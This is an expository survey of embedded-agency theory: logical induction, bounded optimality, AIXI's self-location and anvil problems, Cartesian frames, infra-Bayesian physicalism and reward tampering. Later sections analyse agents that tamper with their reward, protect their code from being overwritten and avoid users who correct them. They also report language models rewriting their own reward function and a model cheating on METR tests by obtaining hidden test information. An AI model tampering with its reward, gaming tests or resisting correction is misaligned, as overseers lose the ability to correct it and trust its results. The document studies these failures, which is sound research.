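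The market also assigns sensible probabilities to statements about the digits of π. In a series of statements that ever more remote digits are 7s, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 10 cents if no efficient method that uses the market's prices can pick out a subseries in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price moves to $0 or $1 only when the digit becomes known. Nobody has proved that remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense.

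The market can also assign prices to statements about its own prices. For a series of sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents", the price on day *n* approaches 80 cents. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction in such cases by answering at random, whereas the market's price gets so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it is on. The engineer's lamp, which does the opposite of what its predictor forecasts, is the same problem with a threshold of 50 cents. A logical inductor's forecasts for the lamp would approach 50%. It would still lose about 1 bit a minute, as Putnam's argument implies, but no efficient trader could profit from its errors.

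### No guarantee by any particular date

These theorems describe what happens eventually but put no limit on how long it takes. One of them implies that a logical inductor would remain one if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, since no trader can gain without limit in a million days. So the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, the price of "*A* and *B*" is 12 cents and the price of *B* alone is 1 cent. The usual formula would make the probability of *A* given *B* 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

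A good track record is also hard to recognise. Suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the statements in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. A reasoner should give each statement a probability of 50%. But after a cluster of a billion true statements, nearly everything it rated at 50% will have turned out true, so it will look badly miscalibrated although it made no mistake.

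Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't direct its computation toward a particular question, such as whether the delivery robot's camera images show a shut gate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a usable estimate of how much computation a task needs, so we can't use it to show that a particular system will fail to work something out by a given time.

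Some gaps are unavoidable. If a program never halts but the axioms of arithmetic can't prove this, a logical inductor never becomes certain that the program runs forever, though it does learn not to expect the program to halt within any computable time limit. No computable method can have beliefs that are consistent in the limit and also become certain of true general statements as it checks more and more of their instances.

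The result by Mercier and colleagues explains why a logical inductor's beliefs are consistent only in the limit. Each day's prices are computable, so they can't satisfy all the axioms, while the limiting prices do satisfy them and so can't be computed. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes, and suggest allowing "impossible worlds" that contain contradictions. Logical induction, which they don't discuss, already does something close to this, because the labellings used to value a trader's shares may contradict theorems that nobody has proved yet. Their paper gives a sharper proof that computability conflicts with the axioms, but no faster method for assigning probabilities.

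*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in games between programs that read each other's code. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and if it runs out of time, it acts the same whether the proof was nearly finished or the search was hopeless. An agent with a logical inductor could assign a probability to the other program's cooperation and revise it as the search continues. It would still need a way to turn that probability into a choice, and the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem showed how that step can fail.

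### The best program for a given machine

One response is to stop asking which act is rational and ask which program is. Good drew a distinction like this in 1971, between perfect ("type I") rationality and a "type II" rationality that takes the cost of thinking into account. Herbert Simon had studied agents that stop deliberating when they reach a solution that is good enough. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian make the standard exact. Roughly, a program is boundedly optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine can run:

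$$\text{best program} = \arg\max_{\ell \,\in\, L_M} E[\,\text{utility of running } \ell \text{ on machine } M\,]$$

*L_M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and the utility includes any effects of the time each program takes.

The delivery robot shows the difference this makes. Suppose that besides its four-minute analysis of the camera images, it can take a one-minute look that is right 90% of the time, whether the gate is open or shut. With a 20% chance of a shut gate, the programs compare as follows:

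| Program | Minutes of thinking | Average total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way | 0 | 18.0 |
| Always take the short way | 0 | 16.0 |
| Analyse the images fully, then take the better route | 4 | 15.6 |
| Take a quick look, then take the route that seems better | 1 | 13.7 |

The best of these programs drives the robot up to a shut gate on 2% of its trips. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computation would never do that, but this machine can't run one. Russell and Subramanian suspect that it may be a mistake to start from an agent that would be perfect with unlimited time and then try to speed it up, though they say they haven't proved this.

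The definition moves the hard calculation from the agent to its designer, who has to know how often the gate is shut and search a vast set of programs. That works for a robot with two routes, but for a general-purpose agent, finding the best program is usually much harder than finding a good one.

### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that is easier to construct but behaves well only in the long run. The paper starts with a choice between a guaranteed 60 cents and a bet that pays a dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose accordingly, but computing it is probably impossible in practice. Most people would take the 60 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think any theory can settle a single case like this for every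 limited reasoner, so they ask what an agent should learn from a long series of such choices.

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
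- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the tests must show that it promises too much.

The second condition uses a running record. If *M* is the set of rounds in which the agent tested a hypothesis, the record after round *T* is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (\text{reward}_t - \text{promise}_t)$$

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis forever only if this record falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

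Suppose that in round *t* the agent can bet on the 2ᵗth binary digit of π or take a certain reward *x*, which varies from round to round. The two conditions then lead it to the sensible policy:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly *x*. It keeps every promise, so its record stays at zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least *x*.
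2. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average and the record rises. The agent's estimate must therefore end up at 0.49 or more. The same argument works for 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the estimate is at least 0.5.
3. The agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must really earn the larger of *x* and 0.5.
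4. To earn that much, it has to bet when *x* is below 0.5 and take the certain reward when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having hypotheses compete in an auction every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its wealth. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up without limit over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, and so does the average amount by which the agent can overestimate its reward.

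The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and the excess can grow as slowly as one likes. But if the hypotheses are all the programs that run within a certain time limit, no agent that meets the two conditions can run within that limit, except in trivial cases. Putnam similarly showed that a predictor can't be among the patterns it learns.

The theory never uses the reward of an option the agent didn't take, so it can handle problems that a logically omniscient agent can't. In one such problem, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all this and its own choice would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option and expect 0.5, because nothing it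 tests does better. In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" predicts more than the agent gets from the $5 bill, so the agent has to test it and finds that the prediction is correct. A false belief that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this test, because hypotheses win auctions only by predicting high rewards.

In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. When two of them play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the current round, but they can also learn to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that almost any outcome can occur if it gives each player more than that player could guarantee for itself, and the two conditions don't determine which one does.

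Testing every prediction of a high reward is reasonable when the worst reward is 0 and another round always follows. It is a bad rule for a robot if one hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for driving off the loading dock. A single test would destroy the robot, and because the theory ignores how the current choice affects later ones, it gives the robot no reason to avoid the test.

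## How can an agent locate itself in its own model of the world?

To stay away from the edge of a loading dock, a robot has to know that the machine near the edge is itself. Even a complete physical description of the world doesn't include this fact. AIXI never needs it, because its hypotheses predict only its own inputs. But an agent that models the world as a collection of objects, including itself, has to work out which object it is.

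### Bridge hypotheses

Suppose a delivery robot has a perfect model of its factory site, down to the position of every atom. The site has three robots of the same make. In the model, robot 1 faces a shut gate, robot 2 is in the yard and robot 3 is charging. The robot's own camera shows a shut gate. That image is consistent with the model if the robot is robot 1, but not if it is robot 3. The robot can't tell from the model alone which one it is, because the model includes the position of every atom but not which camera is the robot's own.

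A bridge hypothesis is a claim about which physical events in a world-model correspond to the agent's own observations and actions. For example, a robot's bridge hypothesis might match its camera image to the charges on robot 1's sensor, and its command "left" to a voltage on a particular wire. A world-model and a bridge together predict what the robot will see, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to compare one such pair with another. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* sketches an agent that knows itself through introspection, has hypotheses about the universe, and connects the two with a bridging hypothesis, but doubts that babies learn this way.

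*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) describes the wider problem of building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world it reasons about. AIXI doesn't do this. Each of its hypotheses is a program, and its bridge is a fixed rule that the program's output is what AIXI observes, so each program has to include the whole translation from physics to camera images.

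The translation may be far longer than the physics. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example of the trouble this causes in her conversation with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. When someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black, the AI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, but it is a short addition to a program that already prints pixels. If it takes 10 extra bits, the strange hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one, and if nobody has covered the camera before, nothing the AI has seen counts against it. In a program written in terms of atoms, the same exception would have to describe this particular camera, which might take thousands of bits and would leave the hypothesis with negligible weight.

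It is hard even to state precisely what a good solution would achieve. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks which worlds an embedded predictor should have to learn. These worlds should contain the predictor, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for one program to contain another. It is also unclear how to score a predictor that can build itself new sensors or make its world easier to predict.

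Shrinking AIXI until it fits inside a computer doesn't let it model itself as part of the world. Soares considers a version whose hypotheses are all programs up to a certain length that take at most *t* steps of computing per turn. Running them all takes more than *t* steps per turn, so any program that simulates a world containing this version must also take more than *t* steps. This version therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

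### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot run by an approximation to AIXI is holding an anvil over its own head. It has never dropped one there, so it may be curious about what would happen. It can predict that its camera will go black or that its arm will stop moving. But none of its hypotheses includes the anvil destroying the computer that chooses its actions, because the robot plans as if it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens.

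*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Bensinger, suggests that if the robot has learned about its camera, it might instead expect to see better once the lens is out of the way. If it has learned about its body, it might expect to lift heavier objects without its body.

AIXI has something close to a concept of death, because some programs in its mixture stop producing output. If its observations end, it counts all later rewards as zero. Whether it avoids or seeks death therefore depends on where its designer sets zero on the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 in each of its 10 remaining cycles. Staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −4, so it seeks death. Subtracting a constant from all utilities normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here the subtraction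 doesn't change the zeros after death.

Survival also misleads AIXI. An agent may be unsure whether its world is safe or has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle. If it is still alive after 50 cycles, it will have shifted its odds by a factor of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194, in favour of the safe world, even if it is in the dangerous one and has been lucky. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its current course falls to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that an untried action would kill it, which is the belief it needs about the anvil.

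The defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue proposes several ways to give it that belief:

- **Punish the robot a little as it starts to lift the anvil.** This teaches it what its programmers consider dangerous, which may not include every real danger. The robot may also notice that punishment comes only when a hand is near a button, and try the anvil when nobody is there.
- **Add a special "death" symbol that programs can print.** The simplest program that fits the robot's past won't print a symbol that has never appeared, so the robot has little reason to expect it.
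- **Start the robot's life in a simulated hell, so that it fears going back there when its body breaks.** This false belief might affect its other behaviour in ways nobody can foresee.

Hutter has argued that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. But those people could also feel pain, and people who can't often injure themselves badly. The comparison suggests that a dualist can survive with good warning signals, which is roughly the defender's first proposal, but it doesn't show that a dualist can avoid a danger that gives no warning.

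### Learning from small acts of tampering

In 2024, Wyeth offered a better reply, which depends on how AIXI treats its own past mistakes. Suppose engineers hold a magnet to the robot's circuits, and it turns left even though its calculation chose "right". The usual version of AIXI records "left" as its action and learns nothing about the world from the mismatch between what it chose and what it did.

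Wyeth's version ignores the record of its actions. It recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what its camera showed its body doing. It can then learn about tampering as follows:

1. Its calculation gives "right", but its camera shows its body turning left.
2. Since its own choice was "right", it attributes the difference to the world.
3. The engineers repeat this with other small, harmless disturbances, and the robot learns which physical events make its body disobey.
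4. The simplest explanation is that the mismatch depends on the state of a certain metal box. An anvil would damage that box far more than a magnet does, so the robot expects its body to disobey permanently if it drops the anvil.

The robot still doesn't believe that the box produces its choices, but it has a practical reason to protect the box. Wyeth proves a result that makes this precise. Let *f* be a computable rule by which something alters the agent's actions, let μ be the world, and let μ_f be the same world with the alterations counted as part of it. Then

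$$V(\text{Wyeth's agent, altered by } f, \text{ in } \mu) = V(\text{ordinary AIXI in } \mu_f)$$

where *V* is expected reward. So the altered agent does as well as an AIXI whose actions nobody touches, playing a game in which the controller sometimes misbehaves.

This answers one of Bensinger's objections, since a magnet disturbs the circuits whether or not a programmer is watching. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will survive long enough to learn. The robot needs engineers to tamper with it safely before it has strong arms and access to anvils, and it has to extrapolate from temporary faults to a permanent one. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices. With more computing power, it might regard its own earlier, poorer choices as the result of tampering and start seeking still more power to prevent it. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove whether this would happen.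 He also thinks this agent can't reason about which of several copies it might be.

### A ticket for a copied program

An operator pauses a program and tosses a fair coin. On heads she resumes one copy of it, and on tails she resumes two. The copies have the same memories and can't see each other. She offers each copy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. How much should a copy be willing to pay for the ticket?

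Since the copies reason identically, either all of them buy or none do. Let *p* be the price. On heads, one copy gains 1 − *p*. On tails, two copies lose *p* each. The fair price is the one at which buying neither gains nor loses on average:

$$\text{copies' total winnings: } \tfrac12(1-p) - \tfrac12(2p) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac13$$

$$\text{copies' average winnings: } \tfrac12(1-p) - \tfrac12\,p = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac12$$

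The total is the right measure if the copies share a bank account, and the average is right if what matters is how well off a typical copy is. Neither calculation uses the probability of being one copy or the other.

The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, and on tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be 1/2.

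In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 wakings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. But Beauty knew in advance that she would wake, so waking doesn't obviously give her a reason to move from 1/2. Both answers lead to odd results. If the operator made a million copies on tails, an agent reasoning like Elga would be almost certain of tails before seeing anything. If Beauty reasons like Lewis and learns that this is her first waking, she must raise her probability of heads to 2/3, because "heads, first waking" started at 1/2 and "tails, first waking" at 1/4. She must do this even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet.

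The ticket's price may seem to settle the matter, but it doesn't. Suppose a copy accepts 1/3 as the probability of heads, cares about total winnings, and also reasons that buying a ticket on tails means its twin buys one too. It then calculates

$$\tfrac13(1-p) - \tfrac23(2p) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac15$$

It has counted the second copy twice, once in the probability and once in the loss, so it will turn down a 25-cent ticket that would make money on average. The updateless agent that pays in counterfactual mugging avoids this mistake because it chooses its policy before the coin toss, when there is only one copy and heads has probability 1/2.

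Bridge hypotheses raise the same question in terms of bits. Heads and tails are equally simple, so each world starts with a weight of 1/2. In the tails world, the bridge hypothesis must also specify which of two copies is the agent. If that takes one extra bit, each copy gets a weight of 1/4 and heads keeps its probability of 1/2. If it takes no extra bits, each copy gets 1/2, and heads falls to 1/3 after rescaling. A preference for simple hypotheses determines the answer only once someone decides whether an agent's location counts as part of the hypothesis.

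### Judging the agent from outside

Ordinary measures of an agent's success depend only on its outputs. Soares describes a game in which this isn't enough. An agent can take one prize from a box, or break the box open and take ten. Breaking it open requires an enormous calculation, and the box destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Two programs with identical outputs could therefore get different rewards if one runs hotter.

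Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, deal with this by scoring the physical agent. They start with a program that has limited time and memory, much like Russell and Subramanian's boundedly optimal one. Next they put the program's code and memory into the world, which can rewrite both. This already means that no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every world. For any agent, some world reads its code and gives it nothing while rewarding all the others. Finally, they remove the separate computer that ran the program, so that the world itself computes the agent:

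$$\text{best } \pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \text{ of at most } l \text{ bits}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the string of bits that the designer puts into the world, and π_t is what the world has turned it into by step *t*. ρ gives the designer's probabilities for how the world changes the string. The utility *u* lies between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight given to step *t*. The equation has no separate terms for actions or observations.

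Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. If an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, it lasts 10 steps on average. A wall of cells that stopped nine gliders in ten would raise the average to 100 steps. With all steps weighted equally, the designer should therefore include the wall if it fits within *l* bits. The best pattern might also learn to dodge gliders, and it does not need to represent its own goal.

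An anvil that crushes the agent poses no special difficulty, since a crushed agent is just another value of π_t. Copies don't either, because the designer writes a utility function that adds up or averages the copies' winnings, and that function determines the ticket's price.

But the designer does all this reasoning from outside. Soares objects that the definition requires a distribution ρ that already describes what we believe about the world, so it does little to explain how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. MIRI similarly objects that an agent inside the universe can't step out of it to choose its own design. Wyeth and Hutter think the theory captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ. Their equation defines success well for an agent without fixed boundaries,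 but a robot could not use it to work out which of three machines it is.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 as a way to describe an agent's boundary without building one into the world. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives a complete world for each combination. This frame describes the delivery robot with a working camera:

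| Agent's options | Environment: gate open | Environment: gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short way | Gate open, short way | Gate shut, short way |
| Take the long way | Gate open, long way | Gate shut, long way |
| Short way if open, long way if shut | Gate open, short way | Gate shut, long way |
| Long way if open, short way if shut | Gate open, long way | Gate shut, short way |

The frame defines what the agent can control and observe. The agent controls a fact if one row guarantees the fact and another rules it out. The robot controls whether it takes the short way, because the first row guarantees this and the second rules it out. The agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches one of them when the fact is true and the other when it is false. The robot observes whether the gate is open. Without a camera, it would have only the first two rows and could no longer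 observe whether the gate is open.

An agent can't both control and observe the same fact. To observe whether it takes the short way, the robot would need an option that matches "take the long way" in worlds where it takes the short way and "take the short way" in worlds where it doesn't, but no option can do this. The result agrees with Levi's view that an agent can't treat its own choice as information while it is choosing.

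Different frames can describe the same worlds. If the company that owns the robot also employs the gatekeeper, a frame with the company as the agent puts the gate under the agent's control. A frame can also easily include the robot's destruction, because each cell contains a world, and the robot may be in pieces in some of them.

When an agent has copies, someone has to decide where the agent ends before drawing the frame. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, one frame puts one twin's choice in the rows and the other's in the columns. This requires a world for each of the four combinations, including two in which identical programs choose differently. Another frame treats the twins as one agent, with two rows and a single column. Cooperation looks like a mistake in the first frame and obviously right in the second. The mathematics allows both, and frames don't give an agent a way to learn from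 experience where it ends.

### Searching the universe for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is the only one of the three proposals that tells the agent how to look for itself. It builds on the worst-case reasoning of infra-Bayesianism, and its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, as physics does. Instead of adding a separate bridge to each hypothesis, the agent works one out:

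1. It takes a hypothesis about the universe, together with its own source code, which it is assumed to know.
2. It works out where in that universe something is running this code, and what inputs the code receives there.
3. It compares those inputs with what it has actually observed.
4. If nothing in that universe runs the code, it can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

The second step needs a definition of running a program. Otherwise, someone could label a rock's vibrations to match the steps of any calculation and claim that the rock was running it. Roughly, the theory counts a program as running if the physical state of the universe depends on the program's output. If the robot's program had chosen "left" instead of "right", the robot's wheels would be in a different position but the rock would be unchanged, so the rock isn't running the program.

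The towel isn't a problem here, because an exception to the laws of physics has to be written in physical terms, and describing one camera that way takes a great many bits. The anvil is also easy to handle, since the agent can consider universes in which its code stops running. Kosoy told Filan that predictors don't require this extra machinery, because ordinary infra-Bayesianism can already deal with Newcomb's problem.

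The theory records which computations run but not how many times each one runs, so in the operator's experiment, a second copy with exactly the same experiences adds nothing to the record. An agent that cared only about the record would have no reason to count the losses on tails twice. Anyone who thinks two identical happy lives are better than one will find this hard to accept.

The most serious criticism is that the theory restricts what such an agent can want. The agent's utility must never fall because an additional program is running, so it can want a program to run or be indifferent, but it can't want a program not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and it follows from the way the theory combines physics with worst-case reasoning. A hypothesis can imply that the universe runs a certain program, but it can't rule out that the universe also runs others. An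 agent that wanted a program not to run would therefore always have to assume that the program was running, and nothing the agent did could improve its worst case.

Suppose a company wants an agent to prevent anyone from simulating minds in pain. The designers can't express this directly as a goal, because the theory doesn't let an agent prefer that a computation not run. They could have the agent value running happy minds instead, but it would then have no reason to prefer an empty computer to one full of suffering minds. Human values don't seem to be restricted in this way, so either the theory needs to change or its agents can't share some of our most important aims.

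## What happens when an agent can act on its own reward signal?

In AIXI's formula, the agent receives its reward as a number from outside. For a physical agent, something in the world has to produce that number. Suppose the delivery robot earns a point for every parcel it delivers. A scanner at the dock reads each parcel's label, a program on the company's server turns the reading into a point, and a manager occasionally changes the program. The robot can reach the scanner with its arm, and it may be able to send commands to the server. If interfering with either one earns more points than delivering parcels, a robot that maximises points will interfere.

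### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) model all such interference with a delusion box, an imaginary device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything.

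Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four plan much as AIXI does, but they value different things.

A reward-seeking agent would make the box report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Its only doubt is whether the box exists. Let *p* be its probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would then get from honest work. To make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as possible, assume that if there is no box, honest work always earns 1 and trying to use the box earns nothing. The expected rewards are then

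$$\text{use the box: } p \qquad\quad \text{work honestly: } p\,r + (1-p)$$

and the box is better once *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*). If honest work would earn 0.5 a step, the agent turns to the box when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, but a box that lets the agent choose its own observations could simulate success in three. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the box existing, trying the box is worth at least *p* × 2⁻³, while actually reaching the goal is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore prefers to try the box whenever *p* is greater than 1/128.

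A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to replace its observations of the world with ones that are easy to predict. Like the goal-seeking agent, it can then no longer see the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent changes only the reward and can still see everything else.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which means ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. The box shows the agent only what it programmed the box to show, so it learns more by leaving the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows which world it is in, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But this agent avoids the box only because it seeks information, so a company that used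 it to deliver parcels would have a robot that delivered one only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

Ring and Orseau argue that even an agent that only collects reward from the box would have a reason to protect its own code. Suppose the world can overwrite that code with that of a "simpleton", which always sets the box to output 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step until its code is overwritten, and nothing afterwards. Maximising reward then means keeping the code intact, so the agent behaves exactly like one built only to survive. It can still see the world, so it can see threats coming. This argument covers a simplified case and an agent that knows its world perfectly, but the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on much else, because any agent with a permanent source of maximum reward loses that reward if it is switched off.

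### Rocks and diamonds

The robot could interfere with its reward by rewriting the server's program, which changes the function that calculates the reward, or by holding up a picture of a label to the scanner, which changes the information that the function receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these separately because they need different remedies. They count a 1954 experiment as an example of the first kind. James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that activated the electrodes so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

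Both kinds of tampering differ from what researchers call gaming, in which the agent collects reward from a badly written program without altering anything. For example, the company's program might reward the robot for every parcel that reaches the dock, including parcels addressed to somewhere else, and the robot might bring those too.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants only diamonds there. At each step the reward is

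$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each of the two settings, θ, is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. When the agent steps on that square, the setting flips. By mistake, the settings start out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects both settings.

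Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The best the agent can do under each pair of settings is as follows:

| Settings | What the agent brings in | Reward per step | Value to the user (diamonds minus rocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mistake: rocks +1, diamonds −1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| After the user's correction: rocks −1, diamonds +1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
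| After tampering: both +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both settings to +1 and brings in everything. It would do this even if the user had already corrected the settings so that its reward function was exactly right.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now, even for a future in which it will have a different one. If *S_t* is the state of the world at time *t* and the present time is *k*, the change is

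$$\text{ordinary agent: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_t) \qquad\quad \text{Schmidhuber's agent: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_k)$$

Judged by the original settings, a goal area with all three objects is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while one with only the two rocks is worth 2. An agent that judges outcomes this way therefore gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting. *The Veto Variable* reports an earlier result that an agent can safely change its own code under the same condition.

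But the agent will apply this rule again at every later step, using whatever settings it has by then. If it foresees this, it will realise that it would start removing its rocks after a correction. It no longer wants to corrupt its reward function, so it leaves the settings alone. But it now wants to prevent anyone from repairing them, so it avoids the user and collects rocks for good.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it will always act on its current reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. On the grid, it walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects the diamond. If the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks. It may also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to clear out. A designer has to decide whether it is more important to protect the reward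 function from accidents or to let people change it.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails when others can read the function, just as the programs in the twins' game could read each other's code. The agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Another remedy treats what the user really wants as an unknown that the agent has to learn. Such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can to find out what to collect. But it never observes the intended reward, so its designer has to specify how the user's instructions relate to what the user wants. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value the information enough to interrogate the user by force.

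None of this stops an agent from tampering with the information its reward function receives. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help, because the pictures don't change that function. Bill Hibbard suggested basing reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what its camera shows. The pictures would then not count as diamonds, because the agent knows they are pictures.

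The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that a parcel has arrived as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the two numbers. The same reward function would now reward the agent for failing to deliver. The agent's beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that inaccurate beliefs can harm an agent in simpler ways, such as leading it to dry its hair with a pistol. That is fair, but an agent rewarded according to its beliefs can also be rewarded for holding false ones, which doesn't happen to someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

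Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a combination of these designs removes the agent's incentive for both kinds of tampering. They prefer this to blocking the agent's access to the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most safeguards. When they wrote, nobody had turned the designs into a practical learning method for large systems. The designs also don't ensure that the reward function is a good one.

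### Systems that exploit their scores

Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. The clearest later example in a language model comes from a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence, because the rewriting happened in fewer than 1% of cases and the training was artificial.

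Ordinary training can also give a model some influence over its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that developers increasingly train models on the models' own assessments of their work.

More recent observations mostly concern test scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

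| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

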